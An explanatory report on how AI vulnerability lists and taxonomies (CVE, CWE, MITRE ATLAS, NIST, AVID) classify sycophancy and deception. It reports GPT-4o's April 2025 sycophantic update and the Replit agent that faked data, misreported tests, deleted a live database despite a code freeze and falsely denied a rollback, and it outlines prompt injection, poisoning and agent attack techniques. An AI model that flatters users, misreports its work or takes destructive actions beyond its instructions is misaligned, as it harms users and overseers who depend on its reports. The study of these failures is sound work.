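# How AI Vulnerability Taxonomies and Databases Classify Sycophancy and Deception

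## What are sycophancy and deception, and what do AI vulnerability lists record?

AI vulnerability taxonomies and databases are public references that name, sort and record the ways AI systems fail or come under attack. They developed from the lists that security organizations have long kept for ordinary software. Developers, auditors and companies that buy AI products use them to decide what to test for, report and fix. A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for labeling records, and a database holds the records, which may have labels from one taxonomy, several or none.

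Much of this work developed around attacks, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or tricking a chatbot into revealing a secret. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also fail without an attacker. A chatbot may praise a hopeless business plan because its user seems fond of it (sycophancy), or a coding agent may report that tests passed when they failed (deception, at least on a broad definition). Whether a vulnerability list can include such behavior depends partly on what the list is meant to record and partly on what "sycophancy" and "deception" cover, since both terms are hard to define.

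### Propensities, exploits and bugs

A propensity flaw, or dispositional failure, is a model's tendency to behave in an unwanted way in ordinary use, even without an attacker. It is a rate of behavior over many conversations, so a single conversation can't establish it. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. A security researcher can write down the technique it uses, and a defender can try it out.

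*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites deployment data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations without pushback from the user and 18% of conversations that went on to include it. A tester who held twenty conversations without pushback would have roughly a 15% chance of seeing no sycophancy (0.91 to the twentieth power, if the conversations are independent). A tester who did see one sycophantic reply would know that the behavior can happen, but not how often.

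A propensity also differs from a software bug. A bug is in the code, usually produces the same failure from the same input, and goes away when an engineer corrects the faulty lines. A propensity comes from training and isn't located in particular lines of code. The developer can retrain the model, change its standing instructions or restore an older version, and then has to measure again how often the behavior occurs.

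Propensities and attacks can overlap. For example, a fraudster could exploit a model's readiness to agree. But the model has that tendency before anyone exploits it, and the tendency also affects users whom nobody is attacking.

### Sycophancy

In this report, sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Dictionaries define it more narrowly as insincere praise of powerful people out of self-interest, and some early writing on AI safety kept that motive. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in model outputs, regardless of motive, because researchers cannot directly observe intent in most experiments.

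The review covers 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorts the behaviors along two dimensions. The first is whether the output responds to the user's position or to the user as a person. The review divides positions into verifiable ones (factual claims) and subjective ones (opinions), and personal matters into traits (such as abilities) and emotions. The second dimension is whether the behavior is explicit, as in open agreement or praise, or implicit, as in framing, omission or tone. Combining the four categories with the explicit/implicit split gives eight cells. The numbers below are how many papers cover each cell; one paper can count in several.

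| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error (44) | Adopts or validates the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Praises the user's abilities, character or work (12) | Endorses the user's emotional reaction, warranted or not (11) |
| Implicit | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) | Favors the user's leaning through framing or selective evidence (16) | Shows deference or lowers its standards (1) | Puts comfort ahead of feedback that might hurt (5) |

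Research has concentrated on the case that is easiest to score, where a model has the right answer and then abandons it. SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which tests for social validation in open-ended advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. These results need not conflict, because the tests measure different behaviors that are both called sycophancy.

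Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 descriptions of model behavior on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of the respondents, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. That figure is probably slightly high, since 47 of them had written papers in the review and people tend to study what worries them. The ratings are more useful because they show how far experts agree on what the term covers. Averaged over the whole group, the ratings were very stable (a reliability of .960, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of any single expert's ratings was only .184. The group therefore shares an overall ordering of the behaviors, though its members differ on which ones count as sycophantic.

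Experts rated explicit and implicit behavior as about equally sycophantic when it was directed at a user's position (averages of 1.13 and 1.20). When it was directed at the person, explicit behavior averaged 1.15 and implicit behavior only 0.14, close to neutral. Experts readily call unwarranted praise sycophantic (1.74) but mostly don't apply the word to deferential language (0.21).

A category with "sycophancy" in its name on a vulnerability list might cover only giving in to users on facts, or only flattery, depending on its definition. California's SB 1119, one of several state bills that Ye and colleagues discuss, defines "excessively sycophantic" behavior by its likely effect on the user's autonomy and choices, without specifying which behaviors have that effect. A taxonomy of harms could also define sycophancy by its effects and never describe the model's behavior.

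### Deception

Deception raises the question of motive more sharply. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) adopts an existing definition that does not depend on motive. It defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in the people or systems that receive them. An invented citation can therefore count as deception, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to mislead. The paper then sorts deceptive outputs along three dimensions.

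The most disputed dimension is the degree of goal-directedness, which runs from behavioral to strategic deception. Shi and colleagues use the example of a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The model may have lacked the facts and made up something plausible. It may have had access to mixed evidence but gone along with what the user seemed to believe, because training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief served. The claim is the same in all three cases, but only the last is strategic. To classify deception as strategic, Shi and colleagues require functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, internally represents that misleading the recipient advances it, and selects the output on that basis. Their examples include GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment,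 made to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA.

Deception can also be classified by its object, meaning what the output misrepresents. Shi and colleagues list seven objects: the outside world, the model's beliefs and uncertainty, its reasoning, its sources, its capabilities, its future commitments and its objectives. The last two apply only to strategic deception, because they presuppose that the model has goals.

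The remaining dimension is the mechanism. Fabrication produces false content. Omission leaves out something true that the recipient needed. Pragmatic distortion misleads with technically true statements, through framing or selective emphasis. The ICLR 2026 version of the taxonomy, *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, has the same three dimensions but calls fabrication "commission". It covers 35 benchmarks (standardized tests for models), while the longer version covers 50. Every benchmark in both versions tests for false content, but only 18% of those in the longer version test for omission.

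The behavioral-strategic distinction belongs to the best-supported explanation of an output and is not, as Shi and colleagues put it, a property of the output itself. The evidence for an explanation comes from elsewhere: changing the model's incentives and observing the effect, reading its intermediate reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its later actions, or probing its internal representations. This is a problem for anyone who keeps a list, because a database entry that consists of a transcript and a complaint will rarely contain any of that evidence.

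Other researchers define deception more strictly. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du et al., 2026) studies "intentional deception", in which a model deliberately fabricates or conceals information to serve a hidden objective. That definition would exclude most hallucinations, which are confident false statements that models make because they lack knowledge.

Sycophancy and deception overlap, but researchers disagree about how much. Shi and colleagues place most current sycophancy at the behavioral end of their scale, but allow that a model with enough awareness of its situation might agree with users strategically to win good ratings. Ye and colleagues object that this shifts the concept from what a model outputs to what users come to believe, which most studies of sycophancy don't measure. The objection seems partly right. A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure plausibly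 leaves the user with a false belief, but one that gushes over a user's feelings may do harm without creating any false belief. It is therefore safer to look for the two behaviors separately in each scheme.

### What the lists record

Four kinds of instrument matter for the comparison, and they differ in what counts as one entry.

MITRE, a U.S. non-profit that runs government-funded research centers, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of attack techniques against AI systems. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes ranked lists of risk classes, including a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, collects reports of flaws in particular models and systems. The AI Incident Database collects events. Its Incident 1152, for example, groups several press reports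 about one coding agent. A tendency can enter a database of flaws as soon as someone has measured it, but it can enter a database of incidents only after something has gone wrong.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures and found that the systems differ on what a person may report and how to label it. According to their comparison, AVID's reporting form accepts vulnerabilities and hazards, the ATLAS form accepts incidents, and the AI Incident Database accepts all three.

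Longpre and colleagues' broadest term is "flaw", which means any condition or behavior that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, with or without malice and with or without harm so far. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard" because safety engineers and security staff use different terms, with safety engineers saying "hazard" and security staff saying "vulnerability". Conventional security defines a vulnerability more strictly, as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. CVE, the program that numbers publicly known software vulnerabilities, has its own formal version of this definition.

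If a health chatbot tends to agree with its users' self-diagnoses and the developer's policy calls for accurate answers, that tendency is a flaw. It is also a hazard, because a user may skip treatment. If a user does so and is harmed, that is an incident. The tendency is much less clearly a vulnerability in the strict sense, which would require that someone could exploit it and that the exploit would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

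A scheme can cover sycophancy or deception directly, indirectly, or not at all. Coverage is direct when a category names the behavior. It is indirect when the behavior fits only under a category defined in other terms, such as false output or user overreliance. There is no coverage when the behavior fits no category without stretching its definition. A passing mention in an example doesn't count as direct coverage, and neither does a database record that describes flattery at length in its free text but has a label that refers only to accuracy.

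Two events from 2025 make good test cases, since both are well documented and neither involved an attacker.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. OpenAI began rolling out an update to the model on April 24 and finished the next day. The fullest account of what followed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. It says the updated model was not only complimenting users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

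The problem appears to have come from training. OpenAI fine-tunes its models with reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' preference for agreeable answers probably amplified the effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

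OpenAI staff spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) mentions reports that the model supported delusions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

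OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In small A/B tests, which give the new model to some users and compare their reactions with those of others, people seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway based on the user data. It had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI's release process therefore also reflected the assumption that danger comes from an attacker. The company has since promised to treat behavioral problems, including deception, as grounds for stopping a launch.

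Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company already had a section against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the May 2 post to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug." The comparison suits the investigation better than the defect, because there was no faulty line of code to correct and the remedy was to bring back the old model.

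The causal explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company calls it an early assessment. Neither post gives a figure for how much more often the updated model flattered or agreed, so the best account of the case lacks the rate that defines a propensity.

### The Replit agent of July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent much of July 2025 building an application with it and posting about it on X. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on July 17, before any data disappeared, that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports and had misreported the result of a unit test, a small automatic check on a piece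 of code. A press report in the AI Incident Database's *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) puts the number of invented users at 4,000, but the later account by Lemkin's company does not include that figure.

Then the agent deleted the production database. SaaStr counts 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles lost. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but nothing technical enforced the freeze, and his team had not realized that development work and live data shared a single database. When asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin reported that the rollback worked, in posts that LatestLY reproduced. An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental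 body, nevertheless describes the loss as permanent (OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025)), which is a reason to check database records against first-hand accounts.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, did not contest the deletion. He called it unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. The word "lied", which Lemkin used freely, remains in dispute. SaaStr later put it in quotation marks and discussed the false claim about the rollback under a heading that names both deception and hallucination.

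One innocent explanation for the false statement about the rollback is that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as Masad said, according to TechTarget. SaaStr's account agrees. Replit's documentation did state that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack noted, but the agent may not have been able to read it. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, leaves open whether the agent made up its answer or was unaware of the recovery options. TechTarget also quotes industry analyst Torsten Volk, who said of vibe coding in general that a model is unaware of the gaps in its knowledge and "just predicts what 'sounds right'".

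Missing documentation explains the fake data and the misreported test less well, because there the agent was describing its own work. Even so, training that rewards finished-looking results could produce such reports without any plan to mislead, which Shi and colleagues would call behavioral deception. The agent's apologies don't settle whether it planned to mislead. Tom's Hardware quotes a reply in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is another generated explanation, and Shi and colleagues list explanations that don't reflect a model's actual processing among deceptive outputs.

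On their broad definition, the agent's reports were arguably deceptive, and the case is stronger for the day-long run of invented data than for the single claim about the rollback. Wu and colleagues' stricter definition requires a hidden objective, which screenshots and company statements cannot establish.

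## Why does the usual definition of a vulnerability leave model behavior out?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program numbers software vulnerabilities so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same defect. Authorized organizations, many of them software vendors, decide which reports get a number using the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Version 4.2.0 took effect on August 25, 2026.

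The definition in the rules has two halves. The first defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. (Roughly, these mean that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with data or systems, and the service keeps running.) The second defines it as a set of conditions or behaviors that makes it possible to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon joins the halves, so it is unclear whether a condition must satisfy both. This matters for model behavior because the second half does not mention exploitation. The second half is close to the definition of "flaw" that Longpre and colleagues use, except that theirs also covers policies on safety and other unwanted effects.

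### Sycophancy under each element

The product element is the easiest to satisfy. GPT-4o was publicly available in April 2025, and the rules forbid numbering authorities from deciding a case solely because the technology is AI. A record must also identify at least one affected product, for example by version or date, which is harder for a model that runs on the developer's servers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users cannot see which version they are using and cannot reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. But hosted services have occasionally received CVE numbers, and OpenAI published the dates of the GPT-4o update.

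Whether sycophancy is a weakness in the product is more debatable. NVIDIA argues that statistical behaviors of models, such as bias or memorization of training data, are not vulnerabilities by the CVE definition. In its view, the model only applies its parameters as trained, and any fault lies in the application around it. NVIDIA compares the model to a database in an SQL injection attack, where an attacker enters database commands into, for example, a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the website that passed them on.

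The comparison works for attacks on models, but much less well for sycophancy, where the application has no malicious query to catch. OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt, which left the model itself unchanged, but then had to bring back the old model. Even if the model behaved as trained, it didn't behave as OpenAI intended, since the company's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. It seems fair to call the tendency a weakness in the ordinary sense of the word.

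Sycophancy usually fails the exploitation part of the definition. A user who asks about a business plan and gets flattery has not exploited anything. The definition requires only that someone *can* exploit the weakness, which may be possible in some systems. If a company lets a chatbot approve refunds and the chatbot gives in whenever a customer insists, a dishonest customer could exploit its agreeableness for money. But that vulnerability belongs to the refund system, and the same model in a writing tool might offer an attacker nothing. Some numbering authorities also set a stricter test than the general definition. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, for instance, assigns a number only if an outside party has a realistic way to trigger the problem.

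The only harm in the definition that could apply is a loss of integrity, since flattery reveals no secrets and the chatbot keeps running. Integrity usually means that nobody has altered data or a system without authorization, and nobody did that to GPT-4o. But one could read it as the integrity of the output, meaning that an answer should reflect the evidence and not what the user hopes to hear.

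This reading has some support at NIST, the U.S. standards agency. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2024), a presentation to a government advisory board, counts attacks that make a model give wrong answers or summaries as integrity violations. A wrong summary caused by training seems to lack integrity as much as one caused by an attacker. But this argument shows only that sycophancy meets the harm element of the definition, because every integrity violation on Vassilev's slides starts with an attack.

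Another question is whose interests the definition protects. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, observe that a company deploying a system traditionally thinks of security as protecting its own assets, whereas writers on AI ethics treat security as a duty to the people the system affects. The GPT-4o update put users at risk but left OpenAI's data and servers intact.

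The updated model violated an explicit policy, the Model Spec, so the second half of the CVE definition seems to fit better than the first. But the definition requires a security policy, and under the rules, behavior without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The examples of such an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability, or "another violation of security policy", and the last doesn't settle which policies are security policies. A policy against flattery governs product behavior, and few security teams would consider it their responsibility.

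Whether a behavior counts as a vulnerability can depend more on its origin than on its effect. Under the rules, a product that someone has modified to become malicious, for example with a backdoor, may count as a vulnerability. If an attacker had poisoned GPT-4o's training data to make the model endorse users' delusions, a numbering authority could plausibly have assigned a number. But OpenAI attributes the tendency to its own training, which makes the case for a number much weaker.

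The definition makes a number for sycophancy unlikely, but the rules leave enough to judgment that one is possible. If a vendor determines that its product has a vulnerability, the other numbering authorities should agree, so OpenAI could in principle have declared one. An authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such an issue develops, the CVE Program must consider updating its rules. Under the rules, changes in social attitudes can also create new types of vulnerability, though the example given, declining tolerance for protocols that send data unencrypted, is entirely a security matter.

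The usual definition treats deception in about the same way, but the Replit case shows how a CVE record could cover an incident and omit the deception in it. The agent destroyed live data, which is a clear loss of integrity and availability, and security engineers would recognize the lack of separation between the development and production databases as a weakness. A record could describe that weakness fully without mentioning the fake data or the false statement about the rollback.

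### Weakness types in CWE

A CVE record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably one listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE is a companion list, also run by MITRE, of the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2020-29380 is one vulnerability in one product, while CWE-319 is the general mistake of sending sensitive information unencrypted.

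*CWE 1427*, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, describes a weakness in products that build language model prompts from data outsiders can control. An outsider can insert plain-language instructions that cause the model to ignore its system prompt. Testers detect the weakness by trying known prompt injection techniques against the product, according to CIRCL. An employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and CWE's working group on AI contributed to it.

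The CWE-1427 entry explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot tell which ones are malicious. This disposition is arguably related to sycophancy, since in both cases the model goes along with whatever text it receives. But the entry takes the disposition as given and locates the weakness in the product that feeds untrusted text to the model. Cisco describes the same problem in engineering terms, noting that AI systems generally do not separate the channel for commands from the channel for data. A developer can respond to CWE-1427 by adding checks and barriers around the model, without measuring how often the model is too compliant in conversations with honest users.

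MITRE expects to update its CWE category on AI frequently, so the list may be different in a year. The category cites a talk called *AI Systems Are Software Systems*, a premise that fits the mistakes in CWE better than it fits a model's tendencies. The CWE format could probably include sycophancy if the entry described a mistake in development, such as rewarding user approval without enough to offset it. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes roughly that kind of mistake.

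### What CVE guidance on AI covers

The CVE Program published a post on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025, and by that autumn its AI working group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products with AI in them. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1 record that the draft concentrated on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run hidden code. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. That emphasis is unsurprising given the draft's focus, and a working group that had started from sycophancy or false reports by agents would probably have attributed more of the issues to the models.

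Research on CVE records draws similar boundaries. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) asks whether the CVE program is ready for AI-related vulnerabilities and classifies records from 2021 to 2025 as Non-AI, AI Supply Chain or Adversarial AI. A record about how a model tends to behave in ordinary use would not clearly fit any of these classes.

Problems in models have rarely received CVE numbers, even when there was an attack. Cattell and colleagues describe two CVE records that involve machine learning. One concerns an email filter that revealed enough about its scores for an attacker to copy the model, and the other concerns a language model application that let an attacker run code. Researchers also found a way past the machine learning model in Cylance's malware detector. CERT, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published a note on the finding, but it did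 not receive a CVE number.

More recently, the program has been dealing with the use of AI to find bugs. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a July 30 forum on the subject held by the CVE Program (2026). Hallucinations came up there because they produce false bug reports that volunteers have to sift through. The program's guidance on AI-assisted discovery still centers on exploitability. Finders should assess whether an attacker could realistically reach a problem, and should not assign a CVE number to a problem that lacks meaningful relevance to real-world security.

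### Inherent and adversarial risks at NIST

In a March 2024 presentation, Vassilev of NIST's Computer Security Division divided AI risks by cause into inherent and adversarial risks. Inherent risks include unwanted bias, hallucinations, errors in generated data, and flaws in the model's implementation or the platform it runs on. Adversarial risks come from deliberate actions by motivated and experienced adversaries.

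Vassilev assigned the inherent risks to other standards and gave two examples, a NIST publication on bias and a forthcoming guide to secure software development for language models. Neither example was dedicated to hallucination, and he did not list sycophancy or deception at all, though both would count as inherent risks when no attacker is involved.

NIST covers the adversarial risks in its AI 100-2 taxonomy. The 2023 edition, which Vassilev presented, classifies attacks along four dimensions: the learning method and the stage of the learning process at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three would be blank for sycophancy that emerged from ordinary training. NIST planned to revise the taxonomy every year to keep up with new attacks and mitigations. It lists generative AI risks separately, in its AI 600-1 profile.

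The division is a sensible way to share out work, because people who defend against adversaries need to know what adversaries want and can do. But it leaves out some of the effects of training. Vassilev's slides list reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as one way to align a model better and so limit abuse by attackers. In the GPT-4o case, a reward signal built from users' judgments probably contributed to the sycophancy. An attack taxonomy can list such training as a defense, but it has no category for the harm the training does when there is no attacker.

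### Replacing exploitability with the developer's stated intent

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose coordinated flaw disclosure, a separate system for AI modeled on the way security researchers report vulnerabilities to vendors before publishing them. It replaces the concept of an exploitable weakness with that of a flaw, which they define as "any unexpected model behavior" outside "the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. (Longpre and colleagues define "flaw" more broadly.) The vendor states the intent and scope in an extended model card, a public document that describes the model's purpose and known limits.

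Everyone expects machine learning models to make mistakes, so Cattell and colleagues ask for statistical validity in reports about model behavior, which conventional vulnerability reports don't need. One email missed by a spam filter is not evidence of a defect, and reporting it is of little use to the vendor. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, but for most behaviors a report has to show a pattern in a fair sample.

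This fits propensity flaws well. Suppose a developer promises in a model card that the model will endorse a user's factual error in no more than 5% of conversations. One tester finds two cases in 20 conversations, and another finds ten in 100. Both have observed a rate of 10%, but a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce two or more cases in 20 about 26% of the time, and ten or more in 100 only about 3% of the time. If the testers did not select conversations for their results, the second report is good evidence of a violation and the first is very weak evidence.

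The person who finds a flaw submits samples and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behavior violates the model card, and it can reject the report on statistical grounds. The submitter can appeal to an independent panel, which may see the vendor's confidential data. The system would also retest accepted flaws in later versions of the model, which is sensible because retraining can bring tendencies back. The proposal included a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference.

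This approach is weak because the vendor writes the card. Cattell and colleagues say the scope statement's main purpose is to exclude known issues that the vendor cannot or will not resolve within a year. A vendor could therefore put sycophancy out of scope by writing that its model sometimes agrees with users too readily. Vendors that promised less would also have fewer flaws under this definition, so OpenAI, which has a published rule against sycophancy, would be more exposed than a competitor that had never mentioned it. The word "unexpected" causes a similar problem, because people in the field now expect some sycophancy.

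The proposal partly addresses this. The card must cover any use of the model that becomes common, even one the vendor never planned for, and the panel can recommend publishing a harmful problem that lies outside the scope. These provisions might cover emotional advice from a general chatbot, but it is less clear that they would override an explicit exclusion of sycophancy. A promise not to flatter is also harder to test than a promise about factual errors, and the panel would presumably face the same disagreements that Ye and colleagues found among experts.

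### Whether an ethical failing can be a vulnerability

Tuovinen and Halunen examined well-known sets of AI ethics principles and found that most treat security as a means to other ends, chiefly avoiding harm and protecting privacy. A security failure can therefore cause an ethical one. For example, an attacker who poisons training data could make a system biased and so unfair. This doesn't mean that every unfair or misleading system has a security failure behind it.

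They also wanted to know how much real harm the exploitation of AI vulnerabilities had caused, so they set four criteria for relevant cases: a real incident, an intrusion, a demonstrable harmful impact, and a weakness in the AI component itself. The intrusion criterion requires someone to exploit a weakness deliberately, so a system that fails without an intruder does not qualify. In November 2023 they searched four databases of AI incidents and two of conventional security problems. They found 6 cases that met all four criteria, 27 that met three fully and one partly, and 8 with too little detail to decide. None of these cases came from the conventional databases.

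By this test, neither the GPT-4o update nor the Replit deletion involved a vulnerability. A good reason to keep the test strict is that if every bad output counted as a vulnerability, a security team could no longer tell from the word that there is an attacker to keep out. Tuovinen and Halunen make this complaint about AVID, which at the time listed ChatGPT's failure to follow instructions about word choice as a vulnerability. AVID now publishes no new vulnerability records.

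But one of the paper's six cases shows a drawback of the intrusion criterion. Tay was a Twitter bot that learned from its conversations, and trolls deliberately taught it to produce hate speech. GPT-4o also changed in response to its users, through their ratings of its answers, and it also gave harmful output to people who had done nothing wrong. Tay meets the criterion and GPT-4o does not, because the trolls meant harm and the users who clicked thumbs-up did not. That difference in motive may not matter much to someone who received the harmful output, or to an engineer who has to design a safer way to learn from users.

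Tuovinen and Halunen concede part of this. They note that whether an attacker can use a given failure depends on where people use the system, and they advise against declaring any failure irrelevant to security because general-purpose models have so many uses. They conclude that looking for AI vulnerabilities without considering the context of use is not very fruitful. By this reasoning, the same sycophantic tendency could be a vulnerability in the refund chatbot but not in the writing tool, so an entry for the model alone could not establish whether it is one.

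Halunen also co-wrote, with Pispa, *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, which leaves somewhat more room for model behavior. It classifies a vulnerability by the stage of development it affects, the attributes of trustworthy AI it undermines and the effect of exploiting it. The attributes include accuracy and fairness, and the causes include poor training and unintentional bias. Sycophancy on factual questions would fit reasonably well as an accuracy problem from the training stage. But the third step rates how much control the vulnerability gives an attacker. Its scale allows for unintended actions that nobody directs, but someone classifying sycophancy would still have to imagine an attacker to complete the classification.

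## Does MITRE ATLAS have a place for what a model does without an attacker?

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE started it in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, then relaunched it under its present name in 2021. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how intruders behave in conventional computer networks. ATLAS starts with an attacker, whereas Pispa and Halunen's taxonomy requires one only in its last step.

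### Tactics, techniques and case studies

A tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's goal, such as stealing information about a model. A technique is a way to reach that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Mitigations are measures against techniques. Case studies break an attack or a demonstration into steps and match the steps to techniques.

Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. All 16 descriptions begin with "The adversary is". Impact, the closest to a general category for harm, covers an adversary who tries to manipulate, interrupt, destroy or "erode confidence in" AI systems and data. The GPT-4o update may well have eroded some users' confidence in ChatGPT, but it falls outside this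 tactic because nobody was trying to erode it.

Each ATLAS technique is a way of reaching one of the 16 goals the framework calls tactics. A developer whose own training makes a model flatter its users isn't pursuing any of them. Sycophancy that comes from ordinary training therefore has no place in the structure, even if the word appears somewhere in the catalog. The same is true of a false report from an agent that nobody has tampered with.

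Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) is probably the nearest match in ATLAS to the GPT-4o update. MITRE created the entry in May 2021 and last revised it on July 31, 2026. It applies to predictive, generative and agentic AI. MITRE describes adversaries manipulating the data that a developer uses to train or fine-tune a model, to influence the model's behavior. They may add, remove or change samples, alter labels, or "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". The result may be targeted errors or biased or unsafe behavior, which can persist after the poisoned data is gone.

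Much of this entry fits OpenAI's account of the update, but nobody manipulated the feedback. If users had coordinated their thumbs-up ratings to make GPT-4o more flattering, the entry would apply, even if the resulting model had been identical to the one OpenAI released.

Some ATLAS technique descriptions open with someone other than an adversary but still concern an adversary's actions. The entry for Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) opens with a victim who may invoke a tool that an adversary has poisoned. The entry for Technical Blogs (AML.T0000.002) opens with research labs that publish blogs, which an adversary may read to plan an attack.

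Technique entries also have a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The ratings include "Feasible", which means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "Realized", the rating given to Training Data Poisoning. The rating helps defenders decide which attacks to prepare for first, but it doesn't measure how often a model behaves in a given way. If a technique relied on a model's readiness to give in, a model that gave in 1% of the time and one that gave in half the time could both support the same rating.

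### What the 2026 releases added

ATLAS has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. In August 2026, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) listed 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. An index of MITRE's (2026) version 2026.05 data has only 101 techniques, probably because it leaves out sub-techniques. If EC-Council's figure includes them, the total rose from 112 to 170, or by about half, in a year. MITRE now publishes a new release every month, so these counts will soon be out of date.

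A good deal of the new material is about AI agents. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit one joint project between MITRE and industry with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Zenity, a security company that contributed to the first update of 2026, describes five of the agent techniques:

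- AI Service API (AML.T0096): attackers use the interfaces of AI services as part of a longer attack, for example to stay hidden.
- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098): attackers use an agent's tools to collect passwords and keys.
- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099): attackers plant malicious or inaccurate content where an agent will pick it up.
- AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100): attackers lure AI browsers into clicks and other actions that their users didn't intend.
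- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101): attackers use the existing capabilities of tools to destroy data and files.

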